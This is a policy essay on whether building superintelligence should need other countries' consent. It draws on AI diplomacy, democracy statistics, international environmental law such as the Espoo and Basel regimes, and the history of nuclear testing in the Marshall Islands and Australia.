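Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement at the UN. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a meeting would let other governments take part in the discussion, but the statement does not propose that anyone should need the meeting's permission to continue.

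### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about authorizing it jointly. China's commerce ministry said officials held a first discussion during trade negotiations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying afterwards that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he was not looking to open up American technology to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead.

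Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

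In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Trump said minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Three days earlier his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that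 China objected.

The two governments have announced nothing that gives either a say over what the other permits. But the draft agreement treats secure communication channels and notice of large training runs as early steps towards a ban, so its supporters can see the dialogue as a start. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China still wants the UN to have a central role, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that the two powers would run alone.

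### Approval from governments that people cannot remove

Counting states assumes that a government can consent for its people, but most people live under governments they cannot freely remove. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, scores the world's political systems every year. Its 2026 report puts 74 per cent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, in autocracies, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. Only 7 per cent live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also limit the government effectively. In 2005 the share in autocracies was 50 per cent, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

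The two-thirds threshold is awkward because, on these figures, no project could meet it without the approval of autocracies. If every democracy approved a project, they would supply only 26 of the 67 percentage points it needed. Autocracies would have to supply the other 41, or about three-fifths of the total. In the group of four that reaches 44 per cent, more than three-quarters of the people live in China and India, both of which V-Dem classes as autocracies.

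The democratic share of humanity depends heavily on how India is classified. India holds competitive elections, governments do lose power in some states, and many Indians reject the country's classification. Our World in Data, which uses the same source, gives India's reclassification as one reason the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. If India counts as a democracy, the democratic share rises to about 44 per cent, still well short of two-thirds.

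American democracy has weakened too. V-Dem found that its measure of how well Congress and other bodies check the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years, although elections remained sound. A vote by Congress is weaker evidence of public consent if members feel unable to refuse the president.

There are reasons to count autocracies anyway. International law lets a government bind its state however it came to power, and states could hardly have made treaties on nuclear weapons or the ozone layer otherwise. Excluding autocracies would also deny three-quarters of humanity the say that this view is meant to respect. A dictator also has some reason to refuse a project that might kill him along with his subjects.

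An unelected ruler may approve superintelligence for reasons his people do not share. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has criticised the rule that lets whoever controls a country sell its oil and keep the money, because buyers treat the ruler's signature as the consent of a people he may have robbed. A government could sell its vote on superintelligence in the same way. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A vote on the most powerful technology in the world would be worth more than that. Elected governments can sell their votes too, but their citizens are more likely to find out and punish them.

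A government needs less justification to refuse a project than to approve one. An unelected government that refuses leaves its people as safe as they were, while one that approves gives up a protection that belongs to them. This suggests counting every government's objections but only democracies' approvals. However, if approval required governments representing two-thirds of the world's people, no project could pass, because too few people live in democracies.

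The threshold could instead be approval by democracies that contain two-thirds of all people living in democracies, with other governments able to block the project if enough of them objected. The approving countries would then need to contain only about 17 per cent of the world's population. People in autocracies would have some protection because their governments could object, but that would not mean the people themselves had consented.

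### Asking a sample of humanity

A global citizens' assembly could consult people directly, including those whose governments do not represent them. Organisers choose members by lottery, pay them for their time, let them question experts and then ask for their judgment. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this for climate change. Its organisers chose 100 places around the world by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups looked for candidates in each place. A second lottery selected 100 members from 49 countries, who met online with interpreters and wrote a non-binding declaration for the UN climate talks.

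An assembly gives better evidence of what people would accept than their government's guess. It also avoids some of the problems of a world electorate, since 100 people can study a question that billions would have no time to examine. But 100 people is a small sample. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members approved a project, support among a larger group of people who had gone through the same process might be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. With 1,000 members, the margin would shrink to about three points either way.

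The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects more fundamentally to giving assemblies the final decision, arguing that citizens who did not take part would have to defer blindly to people they had not chosen and could not hold to account. An assembly member from Lagos would not represent a shopkeeper there merely because she kept a shop too. Organisers would also have great influence through their choice of experts, particularly on AI, where experts disagree widely.

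These objections matter less if an assembly can only block a project. States could require its approval in addition to their own votes, so that a coalition of governments could not go ahead when most of a fair sample of humanity was against it. A global assembly would be too small to check whether a particular government spoke for its people. Nigeria, for example, would have only about three of 100 members, so checking its government would require a separate panel of several hundred Nigerians. In a dictatorship, such a panel could meet only with the government's permission, and its members might not dare to disagree with the government.

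## Have affected countries ever had a right to refuse?

If building superintelligence required the approval of Nigeria's parliament, Nigeria would have a power that countries seldom have even over a neighbor's nuclear reactor. For about a century, governments have argued over dams, smelters and power stations that might harm people across a border. Joint authorization would extend an existing rule to AI if the law that came out of those disputes lets an exposed country refuse a project, but it would be a new demand if the law entitles that country only to a warning and a hearing.

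### A lake in the Pyrenees

Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, drains into the Carol, a river that flows into Spain and irrigates farms there. In the 1950s France wanted to dam the lake, divert its water to generate electricity, and return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel. Spain said France could not begin without its agreement. The two countries went to arbitration, and in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) the Arbitral Tribunal ruled that France did not need Spain's agreement.

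A duty to get Spain's agreement would have restricted French sovereignty, so the tribunal wanted clear and convincing evidence that such a duty existed. With such a duty, if the two governments could not agree, Spain could stop the works for any reason or none, which the tribunal called a "right of veto". The tribunal said that states usually avoid this by promising only to negotiate, not to reach an agreement.

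Spain relied partly on an 1866 border agreement that required France to give notice of such works. The tribunal answered that a duty to give notice is different from a duty to obtain agreement, since a treaty requiring agreement would hardly have needed to mention notice. It also found no general custom of prior agreement. Governments negotiating a 1923 convention on hydroelectric power had considered making agreement compulsory but rejected the idea.

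France still had duties, and it could not avoid them by declaring its own project harmless, because Spain was the judge of Spanish interests. France had to consider all those interests, including ones that no legal right protected, and make a genuine effort to reconcile them with its own. The talks changed the project. France first offered compensation for lost water. By 1954 it was offering to return all the water, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers. The two countries later concluded the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which took effect in 1970.

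Spain also feared that the dam would let France cut off the river in a future quarrel. The tribunal replied that modern technology gives states many ways to break their promises, but that so far they had not needed permission from the countries they might threaten. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could quote this passage against a rival that feared its misuse.

The award helps such a government much less when the danger is an accident. The tribunal noted that Spain had not claimed that the works were unusually dangerous or would pollute the river. It did not reject the principle that an upstream country may not seriously harm a downstream one, but said the principle had no bearing on a project that returned all the water. In 1920, when France was considering plans to take much of the water permanently, its foreign ministry had told Spain that only an agreement between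 them could settle the matter. The tribunal refused to draw any direct conclusion from that statement. Under the award, then, a harmless project needs no foreign consent, but it remains unsettled whether a country needs consent for a project that might kill everyone in a neighboring country.

### Rivers where a neighbour can say no

Some countries have given each other the veto that Spain wanted. Under a 1909 treaty, the United States and Canada need either a joint commission's approval or a special agreement for certain works that change the water level across the border. Each country appoints three of the six commissioners, so the three Canadian commissioners can together deny approval to an American dam.

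In 1995, Thailand, Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam agreed that each could refuse some projects on the Mekong but not others. All four must agree before one of them diverts water from the main river into another basin during the dry season, but a country that wants to dam the main river only has to consult the others. Cambodia and Vietnam asked Laos to delay the Xayaburi dam, but Laos built it anyway, and it began full operation in 2019.

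A veto of this kind binds only the countries that agreed to it. Egypt has long claimed one over dams upstream on the Nile, based partly on a 1929 agreement with Britain. Ethiopia never accepted that agreement, and in September 2025 it opened Africa's largest hydroelectric dam over Egypt's objections. Similarly, Nigeria could not claim a veto over an American AI project under an agreement that the United States had not joined.

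### What the Espoo Convention requires

Most European countries follow a common procedure for projects that may cause harm across a border. They agreed on it in 1991 at Espoo, Finland, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Canada also joined, but the United States signed the agreement and never ratified it.

UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2015) covers listed activities, including nuclear power stations. If a member plans a station that is likely to cause significant harm abroad, its government must notify the countries at risk no later than it tells its own public. If a notified country wants to take part, the government planning the station must have the likely effects studied, send that country the study, and give people in the affected areas the same chance to comment as its own citizens. The governments then discuss ways to reduce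 the harm, which can include abandoning the project. The country planning the station makes the final decision, taking "due account" of what it has heard, and sends the others its reasons.

The country planning the activity never needs the agreement of the countries it might affect. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out steps in much the same order. If two governments disagree about whether harm is likely, either can refer the question to a commission of experts, whose findings are only advisory. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice or to compulsory arbitration only if both countries have accepted that in advance.

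The convention would fit AI badly. AI is not on its list of activities, though two members can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. The convention also excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature", so it might not cover a danger that threatened every country alike, even though it would cover a leak that poisoned Ireland.

Craik (2007), in *Deliberation and Legitimacy in Transnational Governance*, acknowledges that duties to assess environmental effects do not oblige anyone to avoid causing them. He argues that these duties can still make a decision more legitimate, because officials have to answer the people affected and justify what they do. He draws on the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who hold that the losers need not agree with a decision, as long as the reasons for it are good enough to keep them taking part and the rules stay open to revision.

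This is persuasive for a power station, because an Irish fishing village that loses one argument can return with better evidence, and the government may change the safety rules. If a technology caused human extinction, no one would be left to revise the decision.

### Two nuclear plants that went ahead

Hinkley Point C is a pair of reactors that the French state company EDF is building on the English coast, 150 miles from Ireland. Britain approved it in 2013 without notifying its neighbours, because officials thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, complained to the committee that monitors the Espoo Convention. Energy Voice reported that the committee had a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". The committee thought Britain should have notified countries that an accident could affect, however unlikely the accident. By June 2016 it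 had found against Britain, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016).

Britain wrote to Ireland that December, repeating that it did not have to consult anyone but asking whether notification would still be useful (Oireachtas, 2018, an Irish parliamentary record).

Work at the site had already begun. According to SimplySwitch, a price-comparison website, the committee worried that continuing might influence the countries Britain was asking and make any consultation "irrelevant". The committee invited Britain to consider refraining from further work. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that EDF said it had carried out all the necessary assessments and that the UK Supreme Court had already rejected a challenge from An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity.

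Members of the Espoo Convention were due to rule in Minsk in June 2017 on whether Britain had complied with it over the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) reports that they endorsed no decision, and attributes this to politics and the nuclear lobby. The next month the UK government (2017) invited Germany to comment on the plant's possible effects, while still denying any breach. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) reports that in February 2019 the members adopted a decision on Britain's compliance by a three-quarters vote and recalled that such decisions bind all of them. *Hinkley Point C* (2026), by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, describes an inspection in June 2026, during installation and commissioning.

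The dispute over Ostrovets was more bitter. Belarus built this nuclear plant about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Lithuania complained in 2011 that Belarus had not answered its main questions about safety, according to *The construction site of the Ostrovets NPP*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In April 2013, the committee found that Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to the ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*.

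The Espoo Convention's members agreed that Belarus was already in breach when it began building its nuclear plant, and suggested that it ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for an independent assessment of the site (NucNet, *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*). In 2019 they added that Belarus had mentioned other possible sites but had not properly justified the one it chose.

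The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. A month later, the convention's members reaffirmed that Belarus had breached it. They did so again, unanimously, in December 2023 and noted that Belarus had made too little progress (Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment, *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*, 2023). Lithuania had meanwhile stopped buying electricity from Belarus, a heavier penalty than any the convention provides.

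The complaints succeeded, but construction continued. Even if Britain and Belarus had followed every step in the convention, they could have gone ahead over their neighbours' objections. The two cases also suggest that a right to refuse would need stronger enforcement than the convention has, since a government willing to build before consulting might also build before getting consent.

A newer dispute concerns Tricastin-1, an old French reactor. The regulator extended its life in 2023 without a cross-border assessment. The committee found France in breach in November 2025, according to the Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The convention's members were due to consider the finding at their meeting on 1–4 December 2026.

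### The high seas treaty

In 2023 governments adopted a treaty to protect life in the parts of the ocean that belong to no country. Morocco's ratification in September 2025 brought the total to the required 60, and the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. The United States had signed but not ratified it by then.

The high seas were a promising place to require consent, because no government can claim to be merely using its own territory there. The high seas treaty requires a government to screen any activity it controls there if the effects may be more than minor or brief. If the government has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or serious harm, it must order a full assessment, publish it and consult the states most likely to suffer. Other members can send their concerns to a scientific committee. But the government that controls the activity decides whether it may go ahead,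 although some proposals during the negotiations would have given that decision to the members collectively.

Under the treaty, the government can give approval only after determining that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm. Other members can use the compulsory courts and tribunals of the law of the sea, which gives them a better remedy than Lithuania had. But a tribunal would judge the care the government took, and the other members would still have no right to refuse.

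### Shipments that need permission

In 1988 Nigeria discovered that Italian traders had shipped thousands of tonnes of toxic waste to the port of Koko and stored it in a local man's yard. Nigeria recalled its ambassador from Rome and made Italy take the waste back. The scandal helped persuade governments to adopt the Basel Convention the following year.

Under that convention, a country may not let hazardous waste leave until the receiving country has agreed in writing. Normally, any country the waste will pass through must also agree. If an exporter ships waste without permission, the exporter's government must take it back or arrange safe disposal. Since 2019, an amendment has also barred the richer countries that have accepted it from sending hazardous waste to poorer countries, even if the poorer countries consent. The amendment's supporters feared that poor governments might agree to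 take waste that would harm their people.

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 applies a similar rule to pesticides and industrial chemicals on an agreed list. Each member decides whether to accept a listed chemical, refuse it or accept it on conditions, and exporting countries must make their companies comply. Members added the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion in 2025. But new listings normally need consensus, and a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006. An importing country can still ban chrysotile under its own law, but the exporting country has no duty under the convention to help enforce the ban.

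The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. The importing country must agree before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment. Failure to reply in time does not count as consent.

These rules give poor countries as well as rich ones a right to refuse. But each rule applies to deliberate shipments to a known destination, which customs officers can stop, and one country's refusal leaves the others free to accept. Nigeria can turn away a pesticide but cannot stop Germany from making it. Similarly, it could refuse to import AI servers or block a chatbot, but this right would not cover an American superintelligence that escaped, because it would not arrive as an import.

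### A mosquito that spreads its own genes

Gene drives show how little these rules help when nobody ships anything. An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to about half its offspring. Scientists can now build a genetic element, called a gene drive, that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. They hope to use gene drives against malaria by making the mosquitoes that carry the disease infertile or unable to transmit it.

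The spread can be calculated for an idealized case in which the copying never fails and mosquitoes mate at random. A mosquito then passes on an unaltered copy only when both of its copies are unaltered. If *w* is the share of gene copies in the population that lack the drive, this is true of *w*² of the mosquitoes, so the unaltered share falls to *w*², then *w*⁴, then *w*⁸. If 1 per cent of copies carry the drive at first, about 28 per cent will carry it after five generations and 92 per cent after eight, which takes well under a year. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1 per cent. Real drives would spread less efficiently, because some mutations block the copying and altered insects may breed less well.

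Mosquitoes cross borders, and in the Sahel the wind may carry them hundreds of kilometres in a night. The Cartagena Protocol would require Mali's consent if Burkina Faso sent modified mosquitoes there for release, but not if Burkina Faso released them at home and they flew to Mali. Burkina Faso would still have to assess the risks and take measures to prevent unintended spread. If it learned of a release that might cause significant harm abroad, it would also have to notify and consult the countries concerned.

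In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to be cautious about gene drives and, where appropriate, to seek the agreement of indigenous peoples and local communities whom a release might affect. The request is unusual because it concerns the people exposed to the risk, but it is not binding and gives neighbouring states no veto.

Nobody was known to have released a gene drive in the wild by late 2025. In August that year, Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, a research group working to develop one, to stop its activities in the country. The group had just released modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Burkina Faso could stop the work because it was on its own territory, whereas neighbouring Mali would have had no comparable power over it.

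### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, usually by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Like fallout from weapons tests, the particles would drift across borders without anyone importing them. A 1976 treaty bans hostile environmental modification but expressly does not restrict peaceful uses.

In 2010, the members of the biodiversity convention agreed that no geoengineering that might harm biodiversity should take place, except in small controlled studies, until there was a proper scientific basis for it. They reaffirmed this in 2024. The agreement is the closest thing to a worldwide moratorium, but it is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2023, African environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024,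 governments could not agree even to set up a group of experts to study it.

Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur from Baja California without asking permission. Mexico was refusing launches from its own territory. If the start-up had launched the balloons from Nevada, Mexico could have protested but would have had no established right to stop them.

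Governments have gone further at sea, where they already had a treaty against dumping waste, the London Protocol. Some companies hoped to fertilize the ocean with iron so that plankton would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2013 the protocol's members adopted an amendment that would allow this only for genuine research, after an assessment and consultation with countries it might affect. Two-thirds of the members must accept it before it takes effect, and by 2025 only a handful had. In 2023 the members said governments should also defer four other techniques, including brightening clouds over the sea, except for legitimate research. Australia has tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef under its own rules.

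The table compares the main regimes. It separates the Cartagena rules for shipments from those for organisms that spread by accident.

| Regime | Notice | Assessment | Consultation | Consent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–Spain border agreement, 1866 | Yes | Not required | Yes | No | Arbitration under a later treaty |
| Espoo Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Findings by members; a court only if both states accept |
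| High seas treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law of the sea courts and tribunals |
| Basel Convention | Yes | Information on the waste | Through the request for consent | Yes | Exporting state takes the waste back |
| Rotterdam Convention | Yes | Expert review before listing | Limited | Yes, for listed chemicals | Exporting state must make companies comply |
| Cartagena Protocol, shipments | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes, before first release | State of origin removes illegal shipments |
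| Cartagena Protocol, accidental spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Emergency measures |
| London Protocol amendment, not in force in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Arbitration |

### What would give other countries a veto

The evidence favours the view that a national decision is legally enough if the country meets its duties to others. A state usually has to warn its neighbours, listen to them and study the danger, but it needs their consent only for shipments and under a few special treaties. Supporters of wider consent cannot say that the law already requires it for superintelligence.

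Whether affected countries have a moral right to refuse is less settled. Almost every country wants to build dams, factories and power stations near a border, so each can gain by giving up a veto over its neighbours' projects in return for control of its own. This bargain is an exchange of risks, like Hansson's example of drivers and pedestrians, and it offers little to the many countries that could not build superintelligence.

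A treaty could create a veto by adapting the Basel rule, so that no member could authorize superintelligence until a specified group of other states had agreed in writing. The treaty would matter only if the United States and China joined. Amending the Espoo Convention would be less useful. Its members can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, but the amendment would bind only the members that ratified it. It would also have to remove the convention's exception for global effects.

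The World Court could recognize a right to refuse without a new treaty. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion by majority vote, as it did on climate change, and the United States could not veto the request. The court would have to say that no amount of care entitles a state to expose another country's people to a serious risk of extinction against that country's will. An opinion that only required states to exercise due diligence would add little. Spain did not ask the tribunal to decide a question like that in 1957, because only water that France had promised to return was at stake.

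## What nuclear testing shows about acting without consent

Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons above ground, and some of the fallout reached every country. People near the test sites faced a more definite danger than people near a nuclear power station, who fear an accident, because the governments knew that radioactive dust would come down somewhere. These tests are the nearest precedent for a government that endangers people abroad on its own authority.

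### Castle Bravo

In 1946 the US Navy wanted to test atomic bombs at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands that American forces had taken from Japan during the war. It asked the 162 residents to leave, and they agreed. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) point out in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for a US defence agency, that traditional Marshallese culture gave the islanders no way to refuse. By early 1948 they were starving on the poorer atoll where the Navy had settled them.

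The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations as part of a trust territory, under an agreement that the Security Council unanimously approved in 1947. The agreement allowed American bases and troops but did not mention nuclear tests. Congress debated the agreement, and it created and funded the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. Congress did not vote on individual tests, which the commission proposed and the president approved.

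The Bravo test, part of the Castle series, took place at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Kunkle and Ristvet argue that an explosion of the expected size would still have contaminated the inhabited atolls, although people often blame the miscalculation. They also found that the bomb's designers had calculated 15 million tons as the upper limit and had sent that figure to the scientists in charge eleven days before the test.

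On their account, the more important mistake was to leave people on those atolls. Before the first large hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, the Americans moved everyone off the nearest inhabited atoll. Instruments then recorded surprisingly little fallout. Planners for the 1954 series, who were also short of money, concluded that the earlier fears had been unrealistic and that they should make every effort to avoid evacuations.

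Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, waited two days for a ship. The Americans left some 400 people on Ailuk atoll, although they had ships available and knew that the islanders' exposure would exceed the limit for their own staff. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from the tests might account for 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the National Security Archive reports.

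The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (Lucky Dragon). They were outside the official danger area, which the Americans had drawn to keep out spies rather than to mark where fallout might land. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed an infection from his many blood transfusions, and Japanese pathologists blamed radiation. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments, reasonably argued that he would not have died without the test.

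Americans could hardly have given informed consent either. The Eisenhower administration had told them only that there would be tests in the Pacific that year, and the Atomic Energy Commission took almost a year to confirm the size of the explosion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Shapiro (1954) protested against the tests in *Experiment in Annihilation* under a false name because he feared McCarthyism. The case for national decisions depends on voters being able to judge what their government does, and secrecy kept Americans from doing so.

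### The islanders' petition

On 20 April 1954, leaders of the Marshallese Congress, which represented the islands' municipalities, asked the United Nations to stop the tests. Their petition, included in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), describes the American administration as the most agreeable the islanders could remember, but says that land is "the very life of the people" and that the tests were taking it away. The petition names eleven committee members and 100 other citizens as signatories. They offered to collect more names, but warned that a boat would need three months to go round all the islands.

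The petitioners also asked that, if the tests had to continue, the Americans move people to safety before each explosion, teach them how to protect themselves, train local health workers and set aside enough money to pay for lost homes and land. The islanders would accept testing on these terms, as a second choice, only if it was "absolutely necessary for the eventual well being of all the people of this world", but they did not say who should decide whether it was.

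In the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories, India proposed that the nuclear tests stop until the World Court had advised on whether they were legal. According to Gerig's *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Dependent Area Affairs*, a State Department record, only India and Syria supported the main paragraphs of the draft. Seven of the 12 members voted against, including all six that governed trust territories themselves, and three abstained.

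The Council then adopted, by nine votes to three, a resolution from Britain, France and Belgium. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Marshallese people* (1954) dates the resolution to 15 July. According to Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament, the resolution recommended the precautions the petitioners had asked for if the United States considered further tests necessary for world peace and security. The petition had left open who would decide whether tests were necessary, and the resolution gave that decision to the government that wanted them.

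The United States called the islanders' suggestions "eminently reasonable" and told them they had no medical reason to expect permanent harm. Hansard for November 1954 records that the United States accepted the Council's recommendation. It carried out 50 of its 67 tests in the islands after the resolution. The islanders petitioned again in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (1956) included a news release about the UN's "blessing" of nuclear tests.

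*H-Bomb Tests in Pacific*, a newspaper report from July 1954, quotes sources in the Council as saying that the United States had met its obligations by giving notice of the tests in April 1953, and that the Soviet Union had not objected at the time. But the Marshallese had not got back the land they lost, unlike the Spanish farmers below Lake Lanoux, who were to get all their water back.

### What the tribunal awarded and what claimants received

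In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests, without accepting legal liability. Kuboyama's widow had received about $2,800. The Marshallese had suffered more but waited longer. Bikini's former inhabitants received compensation in 1956, but islanders exposed to Bravo's fallout received nothing until the mid-1960s.

In 1986 the Marshall Islands, which had governed themselves since 1979, became a sovereign state under an agreement that gave them a $150 million fund and settled all claims from the tests. The agreement also provided for a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which heard evidence for two decades and awarded about $2.3 billion for damage to land on four atolls. The fund could not cover this, and claimants received about $3.9 million, or $1.70 for every $1,000 awarded. People with cancers and other illnesses received roughly three-quarters of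 the $96 million the tribunal awarded them. In 2010 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the Bikini islanders' case for the rest of their land award.

Some philosophers would let a state impose a risk if it compensates those it harms. The Marshallese received a tribunal, a fund and detailed findings about their losses. But the United States, which had caused the damage, fixed the size of the fund before anyone had measured those losses. A promise to share the gains from superintelligence, or to pay for its harms, would have the same weakness unless someone other than the government making the promise controlled the money.

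### Were the tests lawful?

In 1955 the *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles on the Pacific tests. Emanuel Margolis argued that the tests were illegal, and Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei replied that they were lawful measures for security. *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea* (McDougal, 1955) summarizes Margolis's case and gives a shorter version of the reply.

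Margolis started from the rule that the high seas are open to everyone. The United States had declared a 400,000-square-mile warning area around the tests, which interfered with shipping, aircraft and fishing. He thought a state could restrict the high seas only if custom already recognized a general power to do so or a treaty granted a special one, and a treaty would bind only the states that had joined it. He found no such power for nuclear tests. He also argued that the tests broke the UN Charter, the trusteeship agreement and rules against polluting international waters and air.

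McDougal thought Margolis had misunderstood how the law of the sea works. Governments constantly make new claims to use the sea, for cables, customs patrols or naval exercises, and the law grows out of the claims other governments tolerate. Freedom of the seas was meant to stop states monopolizing trade and fishing, and the United States wanted to monopolize neither. Since no existing rule fitted hydrogen bombs, he said, the right test was whether the American claim was reasonable, considering everyone's interests. He concluded that it was, because the exclusion was temporary, it had hardly affected shipping and only slightly affected fishing, and the free world needed the weapons to defend itself in the absence of effective arms control.

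McDougal describes realistically how international law is made, and states later adopted something like his test in the 1958 convention on the high seas, which requires each state to have reasonable regard for other states' interests. But he applies the test generously. The National Security Archive says that after Bravo the Americans expanded the danger zone to 570,000 square miles, which caused serious problems for Japanese fishermen. He also relies on the absence of alternatives, but India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had proposed an agreement to halt testing in 1954. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff quickly advised against any halt, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would cheat and partly because America was ahead.

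The editorial weighs navigation and fishing against the defence of the free world, but never mentions the people of Rongelap because its subject is the law of the sea. The omission matters here because the islanders had a much stronger claim than shipping or fishing interests did. Irradiating a village is harder to describe as a reasonable use of a shared resource than making fishing boats go elsewhere for a season.

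McDougal's theory also has difficulty with activities that only a few countries can carry out. He accepts that the officials who judge other states' claims are often making claims of their own, and expects this to produce fair rules, because a government that demands too much will have to tolerate the same from others. That works for fishing and naval exercises. But in 1955 only three countries had tested nuclear weapons, so Japan and India could not gain from a permissive rule in the same way. Superintelligence would raise the same problem, because few countries could build it.

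### British tests in Australia

Britain exploded twelve nuclear weapons in Australia between 1952 and 1957. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked for permission in September 1950, and his Australian counterpart, Robert Menzies, agreed in principle without consulting his cabinet or parliament. In 1952 the Australian parliament passed an act that let the government close off the first test site, in the Monte Bello Islands. That vote concerned security for a test Menzies had already accepted. The British Parliament did not vote on the tests either.

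Unlike the Marshall Islands, Australia was an independent country, and its elected leader had agreed to the tests. On the view that only states need to agree, this was consent. But the people living closest to the desert sites, at Emu Field and Maralinga, were Aboriginal, and the federal parliament did not give all Aboriginal people the vote until 1962. Officials had moved many of Maralinga's traditional owners south. For years they relied on one or two patrol officers to find and warn anyone still living in a vast area of desert. When one of these officers, Walter MacDougall, complained about the danger, the government's chief defence scientist accused him of putting the affairs of "a handful of natives" above those of the Commonwealth.

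Australia also had a safety committee that could stop a test. A royal commission found in 1985 that the committee had at times been deceitful and had allowed unsafe explosions. It also found that Britain had fired its first bomb at Emu Field in winds that a British study had shown would carry too much fallout, without considering the people at two settlements downwind. The committee's power to stop a test did not protect people when its members wanted the tests to succeed. A treaty that gave countries a veto over superintelligence would need to let them choose experts independent of the project.

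Britain paid £20 million towards cleaning up Maralinga in the 1990s, less than half the cost. In 1994 the Australian government paid A$13.5 million to the traditional owners, who also recovered their land. Both governments paid because the commission had forced the subject into public discussion, three decades after the explosions.

### French tests in Polynesia

France held its first nuclear tests in the Algerian desert. After Algeria became independent in 1962, France moved its testing to Moruroa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. It carried out 193 tests there between 1966 and 1996, 46 of them above ground.

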